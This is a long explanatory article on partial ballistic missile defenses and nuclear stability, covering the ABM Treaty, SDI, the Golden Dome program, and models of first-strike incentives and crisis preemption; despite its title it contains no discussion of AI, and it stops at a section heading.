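# Partial strategic defenses and stability: the missile defense debates and AI defensive shields

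## Missile defense and nuclear stability: the background

Strategic defense covers the weapons and sensors that a country builds to stop a long-range nuclear attack. Most of it is ballistic missile defense (BMD), which uses interceptors designed to destroy missiles or their warheads in flight. American politicians, physicists and strategists have argued since the 1960s over whether to build such a defense. Much of the argument has concerned the claim that a shield that stops only some of the missiles can leave a country less safe than no shield.

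A partial missile defense stops some of a full attack but not enough to prevent disaster. Every defense fielded against intercontinental missiles has been partial in this sense. Stopping three of ten incoming missiles saves lives if the attack would have been the same without the defense, but opponents of missile defense argue that the defense can change the attack. A rival government that sees the shield going up may build more missiles, suspect that the shield's owner plans to attack, or decide to act before the work is finished. The owner may come to think that it could survive a nuclear war if it fired first. The question is therefore how a partial defense changes decisions on both sides.

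### The vocabulary of nuclear stability

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can be used, such as a salvo against missile silos, bomber bases and command posts. A country's second-strike force is the weapons it expects to have left afterwards. Missile submarines on patrol are the usual example. In June 1985 Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, told two Senate subcommittees that the Soviets still had no effective means of finding American missile submarines. His testimony appears in *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions.

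President Ronald Reagan (1983), in *Address on Defense*, defined deterrence as making sure that any adversary who thinks of attacking concludes that "the risks to him outweigh any potential gains". Deterrence is mutual when each side can do this to the other by threatening to retaliate. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that the United States and the Soviet Union were in that position in 1985, since either could inflict devastating damage on the other after absorbing a full-scale first strike.

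Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it expects war. Two countries that kept all their missiles in submarines at sea would be quite stable in this sense, because whichever struck first would still face the other's whole force. The Office treated crisis stability as a matter of degree, depending on the difference between the results of striking first and striking second. When that difference is smaller, a leader has less to gain from striking first and less reason to fear that the other side is about to.

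Arms-race stability is a condition in which neither side has a strong reason to add weapons in response to the other's. Two rivals with 1,000 warheads each and no defenses might have it. They would lose it if one built interceptors able to stop 300 warheads and the other built 300 more warheads to compensate. The Congressional Research Service's *Golden Dome* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, calls the two conditions together "strategic stability".

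The strategist Colin Gray, who sat on the advisory panel for the 1985 study, defined stability differently. He wanted a balance in which the United States could start a nuclear exchange expecting to gain from it, and could limit the damage to itself. A good American defense adds to this kind of stability almost by definition, but its advocates still have to show that it adds to stability as defined above.

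### How an interceptor system works

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fired from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston. A defense can try to hit it in any of three phases of flight. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of the North Korean case by a panel of physicists and engineers, explains why interception is hard in each phase.

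A missile's engines burn for three to five minutes in the boost phase, when the exhaust is bright and the warhead and any decoys are still aboard one large vehicle. To reach the missile in time, an interceptor based on land, a ship or an aircraft must typically start within about 500 kilometers of the meeting point, fly at 5 kilometers per second or more, and launch less than a minute after sensors detect the missile. Interceptors in low orbit can pass over any country, but each spends most of its time over the wrong part of the Earth, so keeping one within reach of even a single launch site would take many hundreds, perhaps thousands.

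Next comes the midcourse phase, when the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. This gives the defender time, and the one system that now protects the continental United States, with interceptors in Alaska and California, works in this phase. Each interceptor is a booster rocket carrying a "kill vehicle", which has to find the warhead and collide with it. But in a vacuum, light decoys, spent rocket stages and scraps of insulation travel on the same path as the heavy warhead, and radars and infrared sensors must distinguish the warhead from them. In a 2012 review ordered by Congress, the National Academies called this the most formidable problem in midcourse defense. An attacker can make it worse by setting off a nuclear explosion at high altitude to blind the sensors.

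The terminal phase, as the warhead falls through the atmosphere, lasts about a minute or less. Air drag strips away light decoys, though only in the last ten seconds or so. Interceptors therefore have to be close to what they protect, so a terminal defense can cover a city or a military base but not a country.

Imperfect defenses would matter less if the warheads carried ordinary explosives. When Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024, roughly half failed on their own, and the physicists estimate that the defenders stopped 60 to 80 percent of the rest. About ten struck their targets and did little damage, and most people reasonably counted the defense a success. A single nuclear warhead over a large American city, by contrast, might kill a million people and reduce 100 square miles to rubble. The panel concluded that a defense against nuclear missiles gives decisive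 protection only once it is "nearly perfect", while its effects on the arms race begin at once.

A very good missile defense is still far from a nearly perfect one. Suppose a defense stops each warhead with a probability of 0.9, and each attempt is independent. The chance of stopping all of ten warheads is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. Against 1,000 warheads, about 100 would get through on average. Adding a second, equally good layer raises the probability of stopping each warhead to 0.99 and the chance of stopping all ten to about 90 percent, but about ten of 1,000 would still get through. Real layers would probably do worse, since a decoy that fools one radar may fool every interceptor that relies on it.

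These numbers also underlie the stability argument. A defense that would fail against a full arsenal can look quite effective against a small one, and a first strike can reduce a large arsenal to a small one. Strategists call the victim's weak, disorganized response "ragged retaliation".

### From the Moscow system to Golden Dome

The Soviet Union was the first to start deploying missile defenses. It paraded a large interceptor, which NATO called Galosh, through Moscow in 1964, and it began to build launchers and radars around the city. By 1970 it had stopped at 64 launchers, which the Office of Technology Assessment judged too few to deal with even a determined attack by single-warhead missiles.

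Reports of the Soviet work put pressure on Washington to build its own defenses. In a speech on September 18, 1967, US defense secretary Robert McNamara explained why the United States should not try to defend its cities against the Soviet Union, then announced a limited system anyway. The system, called Sentinel, was meant to guard against a future Chinese missile force or an accidental Soviet launch. But it closely resembled the first stage of a defense against the Soviets, and people living near the proposed sites helped to organize the opposition. In March 1969 President Richard Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, whose main job was to protect missile silos. Nixon said that even the heaviest city defense under consideration could not prevent catastrophic losses in an all-out attack, and that it might look to an opponent like "the prelude to an offensive strategy threatening the Soviet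 deterrent". A Senate amendment to delay Safeguard failed on a 50-50 tie.

By then both governments had come to accept limits on missile defense. On May 26, 1972, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. In Article I, each side agreed not to build a defense of its national territory. Article III allowed two exceptions, one site around the capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. Article V banned systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, the two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart so that they could not be combined into a regional shield.

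In the treaty's preamble, the parties gave two reasons for limiting defenses, one for each kind of stability. They held that effective limits would do much to slow the competition in offensive missiles and would make nuclear war less likely. By accepting these limits, each country agreed to leave itself open to the other's retaliation. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2.

A protocol to the ABM Treaty, signed on July 3, 1974, cut each country's allowance to one missile defense site. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept its Safeguard site in North Dakota. The United States shut its site down in 1976 because it could do too little to justify its cost.

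Missile defense came back as a national question on March 23, 1983. In the passage published as *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), Reagan asked whether it would not be better "to save lives than to avenge them", and called on scientists to find the means of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He warned that this would take "probably decades of effort". He also conceded the critics' main point about the years in between, that defensive systems "paired with offensive systems" could "be viewed as fostering an aggressive policy". He added that no one wanted that. Yet he paired the two in the speech itself, spending about 80 percent of it arguing for rearmament against the Soviet threat, by the count in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004). The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, called the plan "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union", according to Time's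 *Reagan for the Defense*.

The research program that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative, had more modest aims than the speech suggested. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that they did not appear to include protecting the whole population against a determined Soviet effort. Officials described a period of research, then a decision in the early or mid-1990s to develop defenses, then a negotiated transition in which both sides would add defenses and cut missiles. The Office thought that the starting point, with almost no defense, and the end point, with a highly effective one, could both be fairly stable. It worried about the transition, which might last for many years and which a crisis could interrupt at any time.

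The Soviet Union collapsed before any such transition began, and the case for defense shifted to smaller threats. In 1999 Congress made it policy to defend the country against a limited attack, which most people took to mean a few missiles from a state such as North Korea, or an accidental launch by Russia or China. *Defending America* (Trachtenberg 2025), a study by an advocate of missile defense, recounts that President George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build such a defense. In 2016 Congress struck the word "limited" from the policy.

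President Donald Trump went much further on January 27, 2025. His order, the White House's *The Iron Dome for America* (2025), called for a shield against missiles of every kind from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", and its list of policies also included guaranteeing America's "secure second-strike capability". The order therefore made it an explicit goal to pair missile defenses with offensive nuclear forces, as Reagan had warned against. The program was soon renamed Golden Dome, and Russia and China jointly objected to it within months.

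The Pentagon's plans for Golden Dome are narrower than the order. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the general in charge, Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that the first stage would connect existing systems to stop attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders. A second stage would add newer technology. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported in November that the Pentagon hopes to have a first working capability by the summer of 2028 and to finish in 2035. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system carrying out the whole order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. That system included 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage only ten targets at once, according to The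 War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome*. The budget office found that even when complete, such a system would let some missiles through in a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Golden Dome would thus remain a partial defense against those two countries even after 2035, and Congress's continuing dispute over how to pay for it could delay its completion.

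### Four mechanisms

The claim that a partial defense can be worse than none combines four independent claims. A partial defense can make a first strike more attractive, because an owner that has destroyed most of the enemy's missiles on the ground may hope to stop the few that remain. It can trigger preemption, in which a government attacks because it believes the owner is about to and fears that its own retaliation would fail against the shield. It can provoke a preventive attack, in which a rival that sees no war coming soon attacks before the shield is finished because it expects the finished shield to leave it helpless. And rivals can offset it by adding warheads, decoys or weapons that fly around the defense, until the owner is no safer and both sides have spent a great deal of money.

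## How a partial defense can reward a first strike

Suppose one country has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of destroying the warhead it attacks, and its rival has 400 single-warhead missiles in silos. If the rival fires all 400, the defender can send one interceptor at each of 44 warheads. It would stop about 24, or 6 percent of the attack, and the other 376 would land.

Now suppose the owner fires first and destroys all but 11 of the rival's missiles in their silos. The rival retaliates with those 11, and the owner can fire four interceptors at each. All four miss with a probability of 0.45 to the fourth power, or about 4 percent, so the shield stops about 96 percent of the warheads. The chance that it stops all 11 is about 63 percent, so the chance that at least one lands is about 37 percent.

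In the second case, the owner has more interceptors for each warhead, although each interceptor works no better. If the owner divides K interceptors evenly among n warheads, and each shot succeeds with probability p, a warhead gets through with probability (1 − p)^(K/n), as long as there is at least one interceptor per warhead. As the retaliation gets smaller, K/n rises and this probability, the leak rate, falls quickly. The table gives the results for the same 44 interceptors.

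| Warheads fired at the owner | Interceptors per warhead | Share stopped | Average number landing | Chance that at least one lands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.11 | 6% | 376 | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.44 | 24% | 76 | over 99.9% |
| 40 | 1.1 | 57% | 17 | over 99.9% |
| 22 | 2 | 80% | 4.5 | 99% |
| 11 | 4 | 96% | 0.45 | 37% |
| 5 | 8.8 | 99.9% | 0.005 | 0.5% |

The shield stops 24 warheads in the full attack, but only between ten and eleven of the 11 warheads that survive a first strike. The argument therefore depends on how much damage each number of warheads does, as well as on how many the shield stops. A country struck by 376 warheads is hardly better off than one struck by 400, while a country struck by one or none may survive as a functioning state. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment reported that some analysts reasoned this way about the superpowers. In their view, thousands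 of warheads would do such overwhelming damage that hundreds more or fewer would make little difference.

The table also shows that the shield cannot make up for a mediocre first strike. If the strike destroys 90 percent of the 400 missiles, 40 survive, and about 17 of their warheads land in reply. To reach the bottom rows, the shield's owner might aim two warheads at every silo, each with an 85 percent chance of destroying it, which would leave nine missiles on average.

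Striking first may also help the shield's owner by disrupting the timing of the retaliation. An undamaged country can arrange for its missiles to arrive together, but one that has lost command posts and radio links may have to fire in scattered groups as orders get through. Scattered groups are easier to handle for a shield that can engage only a few targets at once, like the orbital layer in the Congressional Budget Office's Golden Dome estimate. The budget office designed its system to "fully engage" a small-scale Russian or Chinese attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*, and a badly damaged Russian or Chinese force could retaliate with an attack of that size. The budget office also cautioned that engaging every missile does not mean defeating every missile, DefenseScoop (2026) reported.

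### How well the example fits the real system

The numbers come from the American system in Alaska and California. The American Physical Society (2025) counted 44 interceptors there, and the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026), a yearly survey by a conservative think tank, gives the same figure. The Pentagon plans to add 21 newly designed interceptors near the end of the decade.

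The 55 percent is the physicists' count of 11 successes in 20 intercept tests since 1999. The Pentagon's figures are a little higher. The U.S. Department of Defense (2018) counted 10 intercepts in 18 attempts, and the Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) lists 12 in 19 as of August 2021. The only test in between launched two interceptors at one target in March 2019, so the agency seems to have counted it as two intercepts. American Machinist's *Boeing, Raytheon Report Successful Missile Intercept* (2023) reports that a success in December 2023 was the program's 13th intercept, which brings the official count to 13 in 20, or 65 percent. At that rate the shield would stop about 29 of 400 warheads, and the chance that at least one of the 11 warheads that survive a first strike lands would fall from 37 percent to 15 percent.

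The system has been tested under easier conditions than it would face in a war. The physicists report that the Pentagon scripted the tests and timed every successful one so that the kill vehicle would see a brightly sunlit target against a dark background. Only two tests used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and none involved several attacking missiles at once. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) says in its fiscal year 2025 assessment, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, that the system can defend the country against "a small number" of missiles with simple countermeasures.

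The example also assumes that the four shots at each warhead are independent, so that one miss does not make the next more likely. The number of shots is realistic, since the physicists expect the operators to send four or five interceptors at each object that might be a warhead. But extra shots help much less if the interceptors share a flaw or home in on the wrong object. In the extreme case, a hidden flaw has a 45 percent chance of defeating every interceptor, and otherwise all of them work. The owner then stops either all 11 warheads or none, and on average about five land, eleven times as many as with independent shots. The real system probably lies between these two cases. Three of the eight failures on the Missile Defense Agency's list, in 2000, 2002 and 2013, had the same immediate cause, a kill vehicle that did not separate from its booster.

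Decoys would change the result even more. If each of the 11 missiles releases three convincing decoys along with its warhead, the defender faces 44 objects and has one interceptor for each. About five warheads land, and at least one almost certainly does. A first strike does not solve this problem for the defender, because any missile that survives still carries its decoys.

These complications make the shield behave more like a filter that lets through a constant share of arriving warheads than like a fixed stock of interceptors. Such a shield rewards a first strike much less. If it always stopped 55 percent, 180 of 400 warheads would land in a full attack and about 5 of 11 in a ragged one. Striking first would cut the number landing by a factor of 36, the same as with no shield. With the 44 independent interceptors, striking first cuts the number by a factor of more than 800.

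The same holds for a much better filter. A filter that always stopped 96 percent of 400 warheads would let 16 through, so an owner that waited would suffer 16 explosions instead of 376 and would gain far less by striking first. The owner would still gain something, because only a first strike would give it a good chance of avoiding every explosion. The temptation to strike first is therefore greatest when the interceptors are reliable but few.

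### When both sides have a shield

In the cases so far, only one side has had a defense, and has used it only to protect itself from retaliation. A country can also use interceptors to protect its retaliatory missiles. The Office of Technology Assessment calculated what would happen if both sides had shields, using forces like those of the mid-1980s. In its example, the Soviet Union fires 5,000 warheads at 1,000 American silos, whose missiles carry 2,800 warheads. American submarines at sea carry another 4,500. With no defenses on either side, the attack destroys almost all the silos, and about 4,500 American warheads reach the Soviet Union in retaliation.

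The Office then gave each side a defense able to stop 1,250 warheads. It assumed that the American operators could wait to see where the attack was heading and then concentrate on saving a chosen group of silos, which strategists call preferential defense. With five warheads heading for each silo, stopping 1,250 saves 250 silos. That is a quarter of the total, so on average it saves a quarter of the 2,800 warheads, or 700. Spreading the attack evenly is the Soviet Union's best choice, because the defenders would otherwise save the lightly attacked silos first, at a lower price for each. The number of American warheads that survive and get through the Soviet defense is then:

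(warheads in US silos ÷ Soviet warheads aimed at the silos) × warheads the US defense stops + US warheads at sea − warheads the Soviet defense stops

In this case, with equal defenses on both sides, the victim of the first strike lands 700 + 4,500 − 1,250 = 3,950 warheads, about 550 fewer than it would have if neither side had defenses.

The reason is the first fraction in the formula, 2,800 divided by 5,000, or 0.56. Each Soviet warhead that the American defense stops saves a little over half an American warhead, while each American warhead that the Soviet defense stops is a full warhead lost. Larger equal defenses therefore make the American position worse. If each side could stop 4,000 warheads, the United States would save 2,240 in its silos but land only 2,740 in total. To land as many warheads as it would with no defenses, it would need about 1.8 times the Soviet defensive capacity,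 which the Office rounded to two to one.

The loss depends on the attacker aiming more warheads at the silos than the silos contain. In 1985 the Soviet Union could do that to the United States, but the United States could not do it to the Soviet Union, because Soviet land-based missiles carried more warheads. The Office noted that equal defenses would therefore have increased the number of Soviet warheads that survived an American first strike and got through American defenses. Equal defenses would have made a first strike more rewarding for the Soviet Union and less rewarding for the United States.

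The figure of 3,950 also depends on which silos the defenders save. In the Office's example, 100 of the 1,000 silos held a new missile with ten warheads, 450 held missiles with three and 450 held missiles with one. If the Soviet attack were still spread evenly across the silos, American operators could save all 100 of the ten-warhead missiles and 150 of the three-warhead ones, or 1,450 warheads in total. The United States would then land 4,700 warheads, more than without defenses. The Office thought Soviet planners would probably foresee this and aim more warheads at the most valuable silos.

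Most of the retaliation in every version comes from the submarines. Without them, the 700 warheads saved in the silos would face a Soviet defense able to stop 1,250, a number equal to about a quarter of the Soviet Union's own salvo. In the formula, none would arrive. This is the ragged retaliation of the opening example on a much larger scale.

### The Office's five levels of defense

To describe shields of different quality, the Office of Technology Assessment sorted them into five levels by what they could protect.

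| Level | Balance between offense and defense | What the defense can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Offense dominates | Nothing |
| 1 | Offense dominates | Save a useful fraction of the missile silos, but not cities |
| 2, "either/or" | Transition | Save most silos, or most of the population from a limited attack on cities, but not both |
| 3 | Defense dominates | Save most military targets; an attacker can do massive damage only by aiming everything at cities |
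| 4 | Defense dominates | Save most cities from a full attack; an attacker cannot be confident of destroying any |

The levels measure what a defense can do against a particular opponent, so a shield can change level without a change to its hardware. The Office observed that a treaty cutting the other side's missiles would raise the level, and that new or better missiles would lower it. A successful first strike would also raise the level, because it leaves fewer missiles for the shield to face.

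This is why the Office worried most about level 2. In peacetime, a full attack could still devastate a country with such a shield. Its operators can protect the silos or the cities, and the enemy does not know which they will choose. But the same shield might work well against what remained of a force after a first strike. The Office wrote that a Soviet level 2 defense might look to Americans like part of a plan to strike first, and that an American one might look the same in Moscow.

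The Office also described how level 2 might discourage a first strike, since the attacker would not know whether the interceptors were defending silos or cities. If it held back enough warheads to threaten cities, it would have fewer to fire at silos, and might find all the interceptors defending the silos. If it fired nearly everything at the silos, it might find that the defenders had chosen to protect the cities, leaving it without a credible threat against them. Some analysts thought this uncertainty would make a government less willing to attack. Others argued that level 2 creates a possibility that does not exist while offense dominates, that of striking first and suffering little or no damage in return. The Office did not settle the disagreement. It said that an answer would require working through many cases, with detailed assumptions about how each side would use its weapons.

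A one-sided level 3 defense would reward its owner even more for striking first. The Office considered what the United States would need to "prevail", meaning to defeat the Soviet Union while keeping its own losses tolerable. With a level 3 defense against a much weaker Soviet one, the United States could prevail only by striking first. If the Soviet Union struck first with its whole force, enough would get through to make American losses intolerable. If both sides had level 3 defenses, neither could do much damage to the other's missiles, so a first strike would gain little. Short-range defenses fixed around silos avoid much of this problem because they cannot switch to protecting cities.

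### Lieber and Press on the use of a modest shield

In 1985 this was mostly an argument about shields that nobody had built. Two American political scientists, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, revived it in 2006, when the United States had begun to field interceptors and Russia's nuclear forces had shrunk. *The End of MAD?* (Lieber and Press 2006) used a simple model of a nuclear exchange to argue that mutual assured destruction, or MAD, was ending. It argued that the United States was on the verge of "nuclear primacy", the ability to destroy the long-range nuclear forces of Russia or China in a first strike, because the American arsenal had steadily improved, the Russian one had sharply eroded, and China was modernizing very slowly.

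Lieber and Press applied their argument to missile defense in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, a companion article for a wider audience. They argued that a full Russian attack would overwhelm any shield the United States could plausibly build. After an American first strike, however, the country attacked would have so few warheads and decoys left that even a modest, inefficient system might cope with them. They concluded that such a shield would be valuable mainly as an addition to an American first strike.

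That is the step from the top row of the first table to the bottom rows, and it depends on the same conditions. The American strike would have to destroy nearly everything, and the interceptors would have to work well against whatever came back. Lieber and Press had a model to support the first condition. The argument about decoys only partly supports the second. A smaller force has fewer decoys in total, but each surviving missile can still carry as many as before, and the number of decoys per warhead determines how thinly the defender must spread its shots.

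The response was mostly hostile. In *Beyond MAD*, the Russian analyst Ivan Safranchuk (2006) reported that commentators in his country thought the thesis illogical, its method questionable and its publication irresponsible, and speculated about why it had appeared. A commentary published by Harvard's Belfer Center noted that American and Russian specialists had attacked the projection for relying on simplified numbers and neglecting how a war might go. Other critics objected that the model was built to answer the wrong question, since it was hard to think of a dispute important enough to justify risking even a small retaliatory strike.

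Lieber and Press did not recommend a first strike or think that primacy would make the world safer. In a reply in *China Security*, Blair and Yali (2006) wrote that Lieber and Press expected global security to deteriorate even as American forces grew stronger. The conditions Lieber and Press described have also changed. China now appears to be building hundreds of new missile silos, which would give an American first strike many more targets.

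### Reasons to doubt the reward

Submarines on patrol are the main reason to think the opening example is unrealistic for a major power. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the United States kept about three-quarters of its missile warheads on submarines in 1985, and thousands would have survived a Soviet attack. A few surviving submarines are enough to overwhelm a small shield. If one submarine with 40 warheads survives along with the 11 missiles, the attacked country can retaliate with 51 warheads. The 44 interceptors stop about 24 of them, and 27 land.

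Bombers and silo missiles add some protection to each other because, as the Office explained, an attacker cannot easily surprise both. If Soviet warheads were timed to reach bomber bases and silos together, many bombers would have time to escape after the long-range missiles were launched. If submarines close to the coast hit the bomber bases early, the United States could launch its silo missiles before the Soviet ones arrived. Neither side could be sure that the other would not fire its missiles as soon as it detected the attack. If it did, the first strike would hit empty silos, and the attacker's shield would face close to the full force.

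Submarines protected the Soviet Union less than the United States, because the Soviet Union kept about two-thirds of its missile warheads on land and a smaller fraction of its submarines at sea. They offer even less protection to a small nuclear power that has few submarines and faces an American missile shield. Submarines also need orders to retaliate, and some analysts in 1985 feared that a first strike could destroy the leaders and communication links needed to give those orders. Submarines therefore offer the most protection to the country with the most of them at sea and the most secure communications with them.

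A second reason for doubt is that no leader could know beforehand how well the plan would work. Nobody has ever attempted a first strike on hundreds of silos, and the Office pointed out that the United States could never test a national shield against the real Soviet attack or learn in detail how the Soviet weapons worked. Today's record of 11 successes in 20 tests is consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate anywhere from about one-third to three-quarters. The chance that at least one of the 11 surviving warheads lands is 4 percent at the higher rate and 91 percent at the lower. By comparison, the US Navy tested its Trident II submarine missile dozens of times before deploying it and still tests it about five times a year.

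This uncertainty should make the shield's owner cautious, but it reassures the rival less. Military planners tend to make the assumptions least favorable to themselves, so an American planner might use the 91 percent figure while a Russian or Chinese planner used the 4 percent figure. The Office divided its level 4 in two for this reason. At the lower sublevel, an attacker that makes assumptions favorable to the shield expects to fail. The owner can be confident enough to give up its own threat of retaliation only at the upper sublevel. The Office added that Americans would be alarmed if Soviet leaders merely believed that they could strike first and defend against the retaliation, even if American experts thought them mistaken.

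Finally, the risk of a single warhead getting through may be enough to deter a first strike. In the opening example, even if the owner's first strike destroys 97 percent of the enemy's missiles and its shield stops 96 percent of the rest, the owner still faces a 37 percent chance of at least one nuclear explosion on its territory. The Office recorded the view that an attacker without a perfect defense could not be sure of escaping retaliation, and that the possibility of retaliation would remain a powerful deterrent. Others thought a determined Soviet leadership might accept losses that an American one would not.

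If a leader could otherwise expect peace, it is hard to name anything a first strike could win that would justify a 37 percent chance of losing a city. This argument against striking first is weaker for a leader who already expects the other side to attack, since waiting would then mean facing 376 warheads.

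## Why a partial defense can trigger preemption in a crisis

A leader who is sure that the other side is about to attack sees only two options, striking first or being struck first. A first strike that would be irrational in calmer times can then look like the less terrible of the two. The enemy's leaders may be making the same comparison, and may treat the first side's fear as a reason to strike sooner.

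The American economist Thomas Schelling gave the problem its standard form. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the US Air Force, Schelling (1958) asked whether two players who would both rather avoid a fight could drive each other into one. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*, in which Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun to investigate a noise and meeting an armed burglar. Both men may want the burglar simply to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

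### How much suspicion is enough

Let C1 be the cost to a country of a war in which it strikes first, and C2 the cost of a war in which the enemy does. Peace costs nothing. Let q be the probability, in the leader's judgment, that the enemy will attack if the leader waits. Striking now costs C1. Waiting costs C2 with probability q and nothing otherwise, so its average cost is q × C2. Striking is cheaper when

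q > C1 ÷ C2

Schelling reached the same kind of rule by weighing two mistakes. Attacking an enemy that would have kept the peace brings a loss of C1. Failing to attack an enemy that was about to strike brings an added loss of C2 − C1, the extra damage from going second. Under his rule, a leader should attack when the odds of an enemy attack exceed C1/(C2 − C1), which is the same inequality rearranged. The rule assumes that the loss from striking first is the same whether or not the enemy was preparing to attack.

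A defense lowers this threshold if it reduces C1 by a larger proportion than C2. In the earlier example, the owner has 44 interceptors and the rival has 400 warheads, of which 11 survive the owner's first strike. Suppose a full attack does the owner 100 units of harm, meaning the end of the country, whether 400 warheads land or 376. Suppose also that 11 warheads landing do 40 units of harm, and that one does 5.

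| The owner's situation | C1 | C2 | Suspicion at which striking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 40 | 100 | 40% |
| Shield whose interceptors may share a fatal flaw | 18 | 100 | 18% |
| Shield whose interceptors fail independently | about 2 | 100 | about 2% |

The shield removes most of C1 but hardly changes C2, because it would fail against the full attack. A leader who thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the enemy will attack should wait if there is no shield and strike if there is either version of it.

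The lower threshold also makes a warning more likely to trigger a strike. Suppose the leader thinks the chance of an attack on a particular night is one in 1,000, and then a radar reports incoming missiles. If such a report is 50 times as likely during a real attack as on an ordinary night, the chance of an attack rises to about 5 percent. That is more than enough to justify a strike with the better shield, but far too little without the shield.

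### Whether fear multiplies

Schelling modeled whether this kind of fear feeds on itself, with suspicion on one side increasing suspicion on the other. He found that it does not between calm, well-informed players, and that the risk of attack either stays at its starting level or jumps to certainty. In his model, each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, suffering such an attack at −0.5, and a war in which both attack at once at 0. Each side also has a known basic probability of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or accident. If that probability is 20 percent on each side, both do best by waiting, both know it, and their fear adds nothing to the 20 percent. If either side's probability exceeds 50 percent, the other has to strike in self-defense, the first side foresees this, and both attack.

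A shield changes where the jump occurs. Suppose both governments know that the rival has a 5 percent chance of attacking for no good reason. Without the shield, the owner waits because its limit is 40 percent, but the better shield lowers that limit to 2 percent, so the owner strikes. The rival can do the same calculation, so it now has good reason to expect an attack, even though its own intentions and weapons have not changed.

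Schelling then found two ways in which fear could multiply gradually. One is nervousness, which makes a person more likely to shoot without deciding to. The other can arise from calm decisions. Every warning system can miss a real attack or report a false one, and operators who demand less evidence miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. When war seems more likely, a sensible government lowers its standard of evidence. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, so the other government has reason to lower its standard too. Depending on the numbers, the process settles at a higher level of risk or runs out of control. Both governments would gain by agreeing to wait for better evidence, but neither could check that the other was keeping the agreement, because the standard consists mostly of instructions about how to interpret a signal.

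### RAND's index of first-strike stability

In the 1980s Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general at RAND, used the comparison between C1 and C2 to grade nuclear forces. American planners usually asked whether a Soviet first strike would leave the Soviet Union worse off than peace would. Kent thought this test was too easy to pass, because Soviet leaders in a crisis might be comparing striking first with being struck first by the United States. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler 1988) defined a stable balance as one in which neither superpower thinks the other has a reason to strike first in a crisis.

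Kent explained the calculation in a memoir that RAND published in 2008. For each side, the cost of a nuclear war is

C = D(self) + λ × (1 − D(enemy))

D is the fraction of what a country values, such as its population, war industries and leadership, that the war destroys. The second term counts an undamaged enemy as a loss, and λ (lambda) sets its weight. Kent used 0.3, so a country cares about three times as much about its own damage as about the enemy's. If each side loses 70 percent, the cost to each is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.79. The index is then

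(C1 ÷ C2 for the United States) × (C1 ÷ C2 for the Soviet Union)

Each ratio is one country's preemption threshold, so the index is the product of the two thresholds. It is 1 when neither side gains anything by going first, and 0 when at least one side can fight at no cost by going first. Kent used the index to compare sets of forces and did not think a single value meant much on its own.

The formula shows how the owner's shield affects a rival that has no shield. Suppose the rival in the example loses 90 percent of what it values whoever fires first, because the owner also has submarines. If the rival fires first, it destroys the owner, and C1 is 0.9. If it waits and only 11 of its warheads survive, they do 40 percent damage to the owner without the shield and about 2 percent with it. With the shield, the rival's C2 rises from 1.08 to 1.19, and its threshold falls from 83 to 75 percent.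 The owner's threshold falls from 42 to 5 percent. The index drops from 0.35 to 0.04, almost entirely because of the fall in the owner's threshold.

The shield lowers the rival's threshold only because the rival wants to be able to hurt the shield's owner. If λ were zero, the threshold would be 100 percent with or without the shield, since the rival suffers the same damage either way. A government that valued only its own people's lives would therefore have no reason to preempt. Choosing λ means making an assumption about what leaders want, which no measurement can settle. In *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory study, Canavan (1997) varied the weight and found that it made little difference for forces of 1,000 missiles with three warheads each, but mattered more for smaller forces and for missiles with one warhead.

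Even a rival with no desire for revenge might see something to gain by firing first. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that Soviet leaders facing a better American shield might strike first in the hope of reducing the damage they would eventually suffer. They might also hope to use up so many interceptors that their remaining missiles could threaten a devastating second attack, which might persuade American leaders not to retaliate. The Office added that the same American advantage should make the balance more stable if Soviet leaders could be persuaded that American policy ruled out a first strike. Likewise, the rival in the example preempts only if it puts the chance of attack above 75 percent, and the shield's main effect is to raise that estimate.

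### What RAND found when it added defenses

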